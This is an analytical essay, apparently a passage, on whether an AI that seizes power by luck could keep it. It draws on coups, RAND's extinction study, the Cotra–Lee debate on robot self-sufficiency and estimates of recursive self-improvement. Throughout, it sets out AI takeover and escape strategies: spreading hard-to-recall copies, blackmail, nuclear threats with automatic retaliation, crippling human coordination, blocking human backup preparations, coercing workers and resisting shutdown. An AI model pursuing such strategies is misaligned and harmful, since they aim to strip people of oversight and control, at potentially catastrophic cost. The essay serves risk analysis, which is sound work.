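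In both cases the winners survived partly because they found allies and took over or built institutions before their opponents could unite. The Bolsheviks in particular became much better at holding power while they held it, whereas the fifth premise is that a lucky AI would not learn this way in time. But six famous cases can't show how often any of this happens. Some of the difference between the winners who lasted and those who fell may also have been luck after the seizure, which is easy to mistake for skill or blunders.

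### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Rulers need other people to keep power. Pizarro could not have held Cuzco without his allies, and Kapp could not run Germany without its workers and officials. An AI would have the same weakness unless it was self-sufficient. People have often helped a usurper because they shared his religion, ethnicity or politics, and an AI that relied on people might find it harder to win that kind of loyalty.

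Rulers can also be killed or die of old age. Of the 773 leaders in Sudduth and Bell's data, 19 lost power to assassins and 53 died of natural causes in office. An AI doesn't grow old, and it would be as easy to kill as a dictator only if it had a single working copy.

An AI that can copy itself could also solve the problem Goldring and Matthews describe. A dictator has to put armies under people who might turn on him, but an AI could put copies of itself in charge of every army and ministry. This would work only if the copies kept the same goals and did not compete with one another. Even then, their shared blind spots would be a weakness.

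Foreign governments influenced what happened after many coups, but an AI that had taken over the whole world would face none. The studies of outside pressure are more relevant to an AI that had seized only one country, or that did not control every nuclear power.

Finally, the data record when leaders lost power, which often did not mean that the people they ruled regained it. In Sudduth and Bell's data, rivals and opponents forced out 270 leaders, and in 102 cases (38%) those responsible belonged to the leader's own regime. An AI could likewise lose power to another AI, which would leave people no closer to regaining control.

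## Single steps that could not be undone

Dictators remain exposed to coups, revolts and invasions because they can't get rid of everyone who might start one. The fourth premise of the argument for collapse is that no single step ends these tests of power, but four kinds of step might. An AI might do what no dictator could and kill or incapacitate nearly everyone. It might also destroy people's means of organising, make its removal too harmful to attempt, or spread its copies too widely to recall.

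The fourth premise concerns only whether anyone could take away what the AI gained by such a step. People have more reason to worry about their own losses, which could be permanent even if the AI's gains were not.

### Killing or incapacitating nearly everyone

Vermeer, who assessed internet shutdowns and electromagnetic pulses for RAND, also led a 2025 RAND study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. It examined three scenarios:

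- If an AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, of which there are more than 12,000, some people would probably survive, because humanity is too numerous and too dispersed. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction like this.
- Engineered pathogens might kill almost everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, and could not rule it out.
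- Mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth too hot for people. The team called this a true extinction threat, but found it unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

The study concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to deceive or persuade people while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The team thought extinction was implausible in all three scenarios unless someone intended it, and that even then there would be major obstacles.

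Vermeer still considers it "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone, and thinks someone might build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development and would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most dangerous gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research.

The study mostly supports the fourth premise, because extinction would take more than one step. After society collapsed, the AI would have to keep acting to find the survivors. Suppose they live in 1,000 isolated communities, and the AI has an independent 99% chance of eliminating each one. Its chance of eliminating all of them is about one in 23,000. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a pathogen would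 have to kill 99.99995% of people.

Vermeer also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This doesn't rule out luck, because an AI could intend to seize power and succeed against the odds.

An AI that only wants power has no need to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* points out that extinction would require eliminating virtually all humans, everywhere they live, and leaving the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A catastrophe that left only scattered farming families would fall short of that, but it might end organised human opposition for generations, because the survivors could not bomb a data centre. The AI would still have to deal with any rival AIs and maintain its machines, and maintenance would be especially hard just after most of the technicians had died.

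Humanity's loss could be permanent whatever happened to the AI. According to the RAND report, survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the species might die out much later even if the AI did nothing more.

### Destroying the means to organise a response

A society can keep its engineers, soldiers and equipment but lose the ability to use them together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how this could happen when failures spread from one service to another. Emergency services and government depend on communications, which depend on electricity. If communications fail, coordinating repair crews is harder, so the failure lasts longer. Backup systems that seem separate may also fail together because they rely on the same network.

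People who cannot come together to choose goals have lost control, even if they are all still alive. Chin and colleagues compare a government that cannot convene to a patient in a coma, who may later recover. This step is unreliable for an AI because people could recover too. Couriers and radio operators could restore some communication within days, and neighbours might never lose touch. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, that a power grid's transformers can take years to replace, though even that would only delay recovery.

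The AI would therefore gain time. In the earlier invented example, an AI had a constant hazard of 0.05 a month. Suppose organised opponents account for 0.04 of that and need three years to reorganise. The AI's chance of lasting those three years rises from 17% to 70%. If it has done nothing useful by the end of them, its hazard returns to 0.05 a month, and its chance of lasting another five years is the same 5% as before.

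Some threats would also remain during those three years. A technician could cut a cable without orders from a government. The AI would rely on the same electricity and networks as its opponents, so it might cut itself off from its own copies. An AI that seized power by luck may not have worked out which parts of the network it needed.

Starting a wave of failures might take little skill, but the AI would have to keep interfering with repairs to stop people from recovering. The damage would be permanent only if people lost the knowledge, numbers or resources they needed to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a failure to recover by some date does not prove recovery is impossible.

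### Threats that people dare not defy

An AI could leave people able to fight back but afraid to. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the RAND study, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, where 9 million people surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

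The Dutch surrender is better evidence about gaining control than about keeping it. Germany had already invaded with a large army and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. It then had to occupy the country for five years, and lost it when the Allies won the war. A comment under the reply says an AI would be in no hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. This assumes the AI could keep control, which is the question in dispute.

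An AI that captured a nuclear arsenal could use it as a standing threat, but only while people believed that it could carry out the threat, that it would do so if they rebelled, and that it would hold back if they obeyed. Even a small chance of attack might deter them. If an attack would kill 100 million people, and people would accept an expected 10 million deaths to be free of the AI, they would rebel only if they thought the chance of an attack was below 10%.

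Several things could push their estimate below that level. An AI that depended on human technicians might destroy itself by killing them, so people could suspect a bluff. Saboteurs might disable the weapons. People could also start with small acts of disobedience, such as disconnecting one building, that would hardly justify killing millions. If the AI ignored these acts, its threat would become less believable, but if it overreacted, people might decide that obedience didn't keep them safe.

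The AI could make retaliation automatic to remove any doubt that it would follow through, but a false alarm might then trigger an attack that permanently harmed humanity and brought down the AI. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each year, the chance of at least one within 50 years would be about 40%. Capturing the weapons might take only one lucky night, but the AI would have to maintain them, guard them and judge when to use them for as long as it relied on the threat.

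### Dependence on the AI

People might also leave an AI in charge because they could not manage without it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "irreversible entanglement", in which AI runs essential infrastructure and markets, people have lost the skills to take over, and switching it off would risk collapse. They expect competition to lead to this, since companies and armies that refused to rely on AI would fall behind. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

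An AI that seized an essential system by luck would need almost no skill to gain this kind of protection, because people would have already made themselves dependent on the system, perhaps years earlier. If a shutdown would kill a million people, for example, and leaving the AI in charge would kill 50,000 a year, a government that looked less than 20 years ahead would leave it running.

But people can become less dependent on the AI. If they trained operators and built backup systems until a shutdown would kill only 100,000, the government would need to look only two years ahead to favour shutting the AI down. The AI would have reason to prevent such preparations, but it would have to tell them apart from the ordinary training and repairs it needed people to carry out.

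Dependence can deter people from shutting down the AI, but it protects the services more than the AI that runs them. People could replace it with another AI that did the same work, and a rival AI might offer to take over, so the AI in charge would still have to fend off rivals. Keeping the services running well would also become more important, because people would have less to lose by shutting it down if the electricity failed every week and hospitals ran out of medicine.

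### Copies too widespread to recall

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an escaped AI could place copies of itself in scattered data centres, fund them by theft and blackmail its opponents with private information. If people could never find every copy, they could not eliminate the AI, but it could still lose its power, because a copy that is merely stored somewhere doesn't control anyone.

Whether copies keep spreading depends on how many lasting copies each one makes, on average, before someone deletes it. If the average is below one, the copies eventually die out, even if people never find them all at once. If the average is 1.1 and the number follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of chance events), a single copy has about an 18% chance of starting a line that never dies out. With 20 independent copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. An AI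 that wasn't very good at spreading could therefore become very hard to remove after a few lucky escapes.

People could push the average back below one by securing computers and tracking the advanced chips that large models need. Hendrycks and colleagues already recommend tracking chips to keep them away from terrorists and rogue states. Stored copies are harder to deal with because they can survive without spreading. People might delete every running copy and still not know whether someone would start up a stored one years later.

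The AI would still need computing power, electricity and a way to coordinate its copies, however many it had. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that shutting down one copy stops the others only if they depend on it or people can interrupt them too. They add that people may still be able to control a distributed system if they have prepared ways to isolate its parts and shut them down together.

### Which steps could succeed by luck

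An AI is unlikely to complete a step by luck if the step has many separate parts that all have to work, for the same reason that unskilled AIs rarely got through all ten steps in the earlier calculation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sudden loss of control in which a single AI causes a catastrophe. The AI has to be competent enough to make and carry out plans that lead to a catastrophe, even if it doesn't intend one.

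Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report said current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios writes that AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Most of these abilities would also help an AI keep power. If a step required all of them, any AI that completed it would probably be a fairly competent ruler, and the first premise of the argument for collapse would be false.

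Luck is much more likely to be enough when a process spreads by itself, because the AI only has to start it. Examples are a disease, a program that copies itself and a chain of failures in connected infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the AI need not remain active while failures spread. The Spaniards in America likewise needed no skill to spread the diseases that helped them. An AI couldn't get sick, but a disease could deprive it of the people who maintained its power supply.

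Starting such a process might still be difficult. RAND's pandemic scenario, for example, requires a long series of steps before anything begins to spread. Self-spreading processes also tend to stop before they reach everyone, because some communities are isolated and some electricity grids are not connected to the rest. An AI is therefore more likely to cause an enormous disaster by luck than to end up without opponents.

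### Permanent harm without a permanent ruler

None of the four kinds of step would end every test for an AI. An AI that disabled nearly all its human opponents, had no serious rivals and could maintain itself without people would come closest. The fourth premise therefore seems right for most AIs that seize power by luck, but humanity could suffer permanent harm even if the AI later lost power.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over the future. They write the chance of reaching at least one of them as

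chance of permanent loss = chance of catastrophe × (1 − Q) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

where Q is the chance that people avoid all three outcomes if a catastrophe happens. The formula has no separate term for whether the AI survives. An AI could cause extinction or collapse with one act and then stop working. A permanent loss of influence is different, because it usually requires someone or something to go on holding power, although a second AI could take over from the first.

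Suppose an AI that seized power by luck has a 10% chance of holding it forever and, if it falls, a 30% chance of having already done permanent harm. The overall chance of a permanent loss for humanity is then 37%. If the AI were so incompetent that its chance of holding power forever was only 1%, the overall chance would still be about 31%. But if people were better prepared to recover, so that the chance of permanent harm was 3% instead of 30%, the overall chance would drop from 37% to about 13%. With these invented figures, people gain much more from being able to recover than from facing an incompetent AI.

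Incompetence could make permanent harm more likely. An AI that wanted to keep power would have reason to spare the engineers it needed, but an unskilled one might not realise that it needed them. An AI that did not care about its own survival could also use methods that would destroy it along with everyone else.

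## Whether AI systems could keep running without people

An AI that had completely defeated humanity would still depend on power stations, cables and computer chips, all of which wear out. If it couldn't maintain them, it would lose control even with no one fighting back.

### Why killing everyone might doom the AI

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that both sides could lose a conflict between people and AI, because an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. It was replying to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Data centres rely on an electricity grid, and people run its power plants. Many parts of that system can break, and people do much of the work of making replacements.

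The chips would also wear out eventually. AI Impacts puts the life of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step and the steps spread around the world. Engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship and experience, not from written instructions, and other organisations have found their knowledge hard to copy. An AI that killed these engineers would lose much of the knowledge it needed to replace its chips.

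Electricity is a more urgent problem than chips. Guesses in online discussions about how long power would last without people range from days for the whole grid to months for some nuclear and hydroelectric plants. Chips would fail much more slowly. If an AI started with a million GPUs and half of the remaining ones failed every five years, it would still have 62,500 after 20 years.

AI Impacts considers several ways the AI might avoid this fate. It might work out how to run the whole supply chain on its own, but unless it had practised, its future would depend on skills it had never tried. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but most people have such hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

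Practising first would make the AI easier to catch. It may be very difficult to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but it should be much easier to tell whether it is manufacturing semiconductors or running its own electricity grid. The AI could instead enslave skilled workers, or persuade them to help, until it had learned what they know. But it would need all the relevant people to cooperate, which AI Impacts thinks is much harder than persuading a small group it had picked.

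An AI might not care whether it survived. For example, an AI that took over to improve its score on its current task might not care that the power grid would fail a week later. AI Impacts argues that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power, but doesn't rule out something like a murder-suicide. Indifference to survival matters more for AIs that win by luck than for those that win by skill, because a short planning horizon could lead a weak AI to make a premature attempt.

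One reader complained that AI Impacts had not tried to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so had overlooked obvious partial fixes. For example, an AI short of electricity could switch off most of its chips and keep them as spares.

The forum version of the essay, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI), drew a different objection, that an AI capable of killing everyone in an instant would presumably have planned well enough to make itself independent of people first. That is a good reply if the AI won through skill, but an AI that won by luck may have planned badly.

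Another comment there describes a similar AI, in a scenario the commenter compares to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. A successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 program that someone had instructed to destroy humanity, plays an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It tricks or hacks its way into control of a large share of the world's computers, communications and power, and causes a catastrophe. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the right people, but nobody answers and the phones no longer work. The commenter was looking for the most harm the weakest system could do, and thought AIs too weak to avoid harming themselves might become dangerous sooner than more capable ones.

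### What self-sufficiency requires

To avoid this end, an AI would need to be self-sufficient, meaning that it could maintain and copy itself indefinitely without people. Cotra, who works at METR, defined self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*, in January 2026. Her definition covers a population of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

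To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they ran on. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. In the long run, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks all this would eventually require science far beyond what people know today.

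An AI could rule an empty planet and still fail Cotra's test. It would fail if it kept one data centre running for two centuries but never built another, even though it would have held power longer than any human dictator.

Self-sufficiency also depends on how widely people already use AI. An AI might be capable of running power plants through robots, but if people were still doing that work when they all died, there might be too few robots to take over in time. Cotra thinks AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate their own work once AI can do it. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

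If Cotra is right, AIs may not need to practise in secret. A company that has an AI run its chip factory gives it the practice that AI Impacts thought would expose it. Cotra suggests watching for signs that an AI is trying to become more self-sufficient, but those signs will be harder to recognise once companies routinely make AIs more self-sufficient.

Cotra thinks that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She therefore thinks that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep going for centuries. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she described how this might happen. Probably in the early 2030s, AI becomes better than the best human experts at any task they can do remotely from a computer. These AIs then use human labour to build robots. Within perhaps a year or two, the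 robots can run the chip factories, do the repairs and gather the raw materials.

In this account, people do much of the early building, whether humans or AIs are in charge. An AI that seized power by luck and killed everyone before that work was finished would lose its builders.

### Cotra's debate with Timothy B. Lee

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*, expects all this to take much longer. He and Cotra explain why they disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee thinks there is a less than 10% chance that self-sufficient AI will arrive within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10% or 20%.

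Lee's main reason is that robots have repeatedly spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed any major hardware breakthrough, and he suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back. Likewise, Waymo has working self-driving cars but will need years to replace most taxi drivers.

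Cotra and Lee disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra points out that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, and she suspects that their "brains" are a bigger problem than their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, while a robot that can dance may still crush things it tries to pick up. But he concedes that robots with poor hands could do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, perhaps after someone had redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

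Repair may be a more serious obstacle than hands. A human body can work for decades, but Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. Suppose companies make 10,000 humanoids this year and double their output every year. They would make about 5 million in the tenth year, bringing the total to about 10 million. If each robot lasted ten years, nearly all of them would still be working. If each lasted only a week, about 100,000 would be working at any one time that year.

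Lee also asks how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that AIs may become good enough learners to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

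Lee isn't sure that automating a chip factory would be so profitable. He guesses that machines already do most of the routine work, and that the factories keep people for when something breaks. If so, companies would automate repair work last, even though an AI left without people would need it most. Cotra answers that chipmakers are already struggling to meet demand from AI companies, so they will be under strong pressure to remove every bottleneck.

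Lee expects a similar problem across the economy. It is usually cheaper to have a specialised robot do 95% to 99% of a job and a person do the rest than to build a robot that can do all of it. Those last tasks are scattered across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces, so an AI that needs something from a mine in Chile needs a person at that mine.

Some of the obstacles Lee describes are about profit, which would no longer matter to an AI with the planet to itself. It could use robots that no company could afford to run, as long as it had the energy and parts for them. But if nobody had built those robots because they were unprofitable, the AI wouldn't have them when it needed them.

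Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole process of making and powering AI, and track how the number of people needed falls. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might survive with a small group of people who had been coerced or had willingly changed sides. She asked Lee whether an AI could manage with about a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras and earpieces and did what it told them. Lee thought such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would need far more people, probably tens of millions.

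Even a thousand workers could strike or sabotage the power supply, so an AI that kept them would still have potential opponents. It would also have to choose the right thousand, and an AI that seized power by luck might not know who they were.

Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what evidence would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable the robots are, and Lee would pay particular attention to cost and repairs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still made few humanoids, Lee would take it as a sign that people remained essential. Cotra would care more about whether machines of any kind were doing more of the work of making chips and electricity. She also thinks AIs far more intelligent than people might skip humanoids and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that smart enough AIs would probably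 find some way to run without people, but thinks it might take decades.

### Robots in 2026

The number of factory robots is growing steadily but is far from doubling every year. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026), the world's factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. They installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, an increase of 11%. If installations kept growing at that rate, the annual number would double in between six and seven years.

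This was still faster than the industry had expected. IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* counted 542,000 installations in 2024, more than double the number ten years earlier. IFR forecast in 2025 that installations would grow 6% that year, to 575,000, and pass 700,000 by 2028. Two more years of 11% growth would take them past 700,000 in 2027.

Factories still employ far more people than robots. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. Even South Korea, which has the highest density, has more than nine employees per robot. Robots that move around or work outside factories are less common, but their numbers are growing faster. Sales of professional service robots rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

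These totals don't show how close robots are to replacing the last workers, because even five million welding arms couldn't do a job such as climbing a pylon. Humanoids are more relevant, and IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* reports that companies are starting to use them outside the laboratory. It also raises much the same doubts as Lee, saying that humanoids still have to match ordinary automation on speed, energy use and maintenance costs, and that they need human-level dexterity to fill gaps in the workforce.

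An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would have nothing close to a replacement for the people who maintain it. Its survival would depend on how few resources it could run on while it built one.

### A chip, a solar panel and two robots

In an online debate with an AI safety researcher, a critic argued that robots and solar-powered chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. An AI that took over before automating the economy would also have very little computing power and few easily accessible resources. The critic estimated that it would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots.

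The researcher asked the critic to imagine that everyone on Earth had died, and that one AI as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann was running on a single chip connected to a solar panel. The AI controlled two robots. Each time the robots found another chip and panel, the AI could run another copy of itself. The robots could also repair one another and build more robots from scavenged parts.

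The researcher saw no reason why this arrangement would break down within months. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and GPUs reportedly last for decades, especially if kept cool and free of dust. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and data centres may hold hundreds of millions more. The robots needn't be very good, since students have built clumsy ones for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. The AI might take a long time to start making its own chips, but it would have as long as it needed.

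The AI also wouldn't have to rebuild today's chip industry, which people designed to be cheap rather than simple. The most advanced factories use exceptionally complex machines to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Electron beams can draw even finer patterns with much simpler equipment, but too slowly for any company to use them for mass production. An AI without competitors could accept the slower speed and fill enormous warehouses with electron-beam machines.

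The critic replied that the power grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without electricity. The researcher pointed out that the AI had a solar panel so that it wouldn't need the grid. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a resourceful engineer could get around that with wires and car batteries. The critic hadn't realised that the AI was independent of the grid, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

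The critic still raised an important question, which is whether an AI could take over quickly if it hadn't first prepared to do without people. The example assumes the AI is independent of people from the start, but an AI that seized power by luck might have all its copies in data centres on the public grid and no robots to tend solar panels.

The example also assumes that an AI as capable as von Neumann can run on one chip, whereas today's leading models need many. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* notes that a large AI deployment needs land, cooling, transformers, substations and people to operate it. If controlling each robot took thousands of GPUs, the robots might never find enough chips and power to make their own replacements. But the AI might make its software more efficient before its hardware ran out.

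Starting with two robots would be risky if building more were difficult. Scavenging wears robots out, and the machines that clumsy robots build from car parts may be even clumsier. The arithmetic is the same as for copies of an AI spreading between computers. If each robot builds an average of 1.1 equally good robots before it breaks, two robots have only about a 32% chance of starting a line that never dies out. If each builds an average of two, the chance is about 96%. The world already has millions of robots, so an AI that could reach and power a few suitable ones would have much better odds than the AI in the example.

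### Time to learn

An AI without opponents could keep trying to learn a skill, such as making a working chip, until it succeeded once, provided its failures didn't use up something it couldn't replace. If it tried once a month with a 1% chance of success each time, it would have about a 97% chance of succeeding within 30 years.

The same AI would have only a 2% chance of succeeding within two months, so a mediocre AI needs to start with enough power and spare parts to last a long time. It would also have to learn many skills. If making chips required 100 skills as hard as this one, learning them one after another would take over 800 years on average, which is within the critic's range. Copies of the AI working on ten skills at a time would take roughly 80 years.

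The AI could make its supply of chips last longer by keeping most of them in storage. If a chip lasts six years in use and hardly ages in storage, an AI that ran 2% of its chips at a time could make them last about 300 years. This would require more patience than intelligence, because the AI would have to give up 98% of its computing power. It would also need to keep enough chips running to learn how to make new ones.

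Bostrom makes a similar point on a larger scale with his "wise singleton sustainability threshold". Human intelligence seems to be enough for a patient, united agent without opponents to eventually take over much of the universe. A comment under *Superintelligence 8* suggests the threshold might be this low because knowledge accumulates over generations. Our intelligence may be only slightly above what that requires, but most of our present power came from accumulating knowledge over the past 20,000 years. An AI could start with much of what people have written down, so it might need far less time.

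But people could accumulate knowledge slowly because their bodies heal and they can have children without manufactured parts. An AI that runs on chips has to learn to make new ones before its existing ones wear out. Human-level intelligence may therefore be enough for an AI that can already replace its hardware, but not for one that has just killed everyone who makes that hardware.

If copies of an AI competed for the last working chips, they wouldn't be united in the way the threshold assumes, even without human opponents.

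An AI that seized power by luck might also lack the patience assumed in the threshold. If it overrated its own abilities, it might wear out its robots on an ambitious building programme, though an AI that had gambled only out of desperation could become careful once it was in power.

An AI that killed everyone before it could manage without people would especially need patience to survive, but killing them that early would be a sign of impatience. Suppose half of the AIs that seized power were patient, and that 5% of the patient ones and 50% of the others would kill everyone too early. Only one in 11 of the AIs that did so would be patient.

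A patient AI that seized power would more likely keep people alive until it no longer needed them. A comment under *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* predicts that even a greedy AI would keep some people around, possibly for generations, because this would be the fastest approach and use the fewest resources.

An AI will need less patience as people hand more of this work to machines. An AI that killed everyone today would probably stop working soon afterwards, unless it happened to have robots and a power supply that didn't depend on the grid. If Cotra's forecast is right, companies might already have built everything an equally reckless AI in the late 2030s would need to survive.

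## Whether the winner could become competent after winning

The fifth premise of the argument for collapse is that a lucky winner will not gain the skills it lacks before its mistakes bring it down. An AI that still has human opponents can't spend 80 years learning to make chips, and how long it has depends on its hazard rate. At a constant 0.2 a month, it has a 96% chance of lasting a week, an 82% chance of lasting a month and a 30% chance of lasting six months, but less than a 1% chance of lasting two years. Mediocre help that arrives within days may therefore be more useful to it than excellent help that takes a year.

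The winner could run more copies of itself, train a stronger successor, enlist other AI systems, or get skilled people to work for it.

### More copies

Copying itself is probably the quickest of these. A captured data centre already has chips, power and cooling, so new copies might be running within hours if the AI has the passwords and its software suits the hardware. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company, counting AIs, will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. An AI that captured such a company would have enough computers to run a workforce that large.

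More copies can partly make up for a lack of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI research as work in which more AIs can partly substitute for more capable ones, and vice versa. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The estimates it cites imply that one extra ECI point is worth 16% to 35% more copies, so ten times as many copies would be worth 8 to 15 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

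That is a large gain for a few hours' work, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimates are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks. The trade-off also applies best to work that copies can divide up or attempt many times, not to single decisions that every copy would get wrong.

Watching for sabotage is easier to divide among copies of the AI. In the earlier example of 50 attempts at sabotage, a second copy that independently caught 95% of what the first one missed would cut the chance of missing at least one attempt from 92% to 12%. A copy with the same blind spots as the first would help much less.

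### A stronger successor

Training a better AI could remove the winner's blind spots, which copies of the winner would share. A winner that captured an AI company might have the chips, the data and the company's tested methods. The methods could save it a lot of time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing on final training runs and 90% on experiments. A winner that captured only the chips would have to redo many of those experiments.

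Seizing a large number of chips might be enough to make the AI competent, even without new ideas. In the data Cunningham and colleagues use, ten times as much training compute goes with a gain of about 15 ECI points, nearly the whole gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. However, companies usually take months to train a leading model on large numbers of closely connected chips, and people could interrupt the training by cutting the power or the network.

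The companies' own figures suggest that AIs could do much of the work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Cunningham and colleagues collect several more figures:

- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
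- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. Claude models released in 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months.

Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Much of this evidence is about how heavily the companies use AI, which is easier to measure than how much faster they make progress.

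### Whether the improvement sustains itself

A winner would be in a far better position if each improvement made the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

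Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. The return to research is estimated at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, each ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

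The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 ECI points comes to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of them call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

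This finding supports the fifth premise less than it might seem to. A lucky winner may need only one successor good enough to stop making fatal mistakes, not progress that speeds up forever. Capturing more computers also gives it the kind of outside input that the definition of self-sustaining acceleration excludes.

If one successor weren't enough, the length of each development cycle would matter a great deal, because the winner would have to survive every cycle. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a "recursive reproduction number" much like the one for a disease. When it is above one, improvements compound from one cycle to the next, and this can begin before anyone sees progress speed up. But if each cycle takes three months and the winner's hazard stays at 0.2 a month, the winner has a 55% chance of surviving the first cycle and a 9% chance of surviving through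 the fourth.

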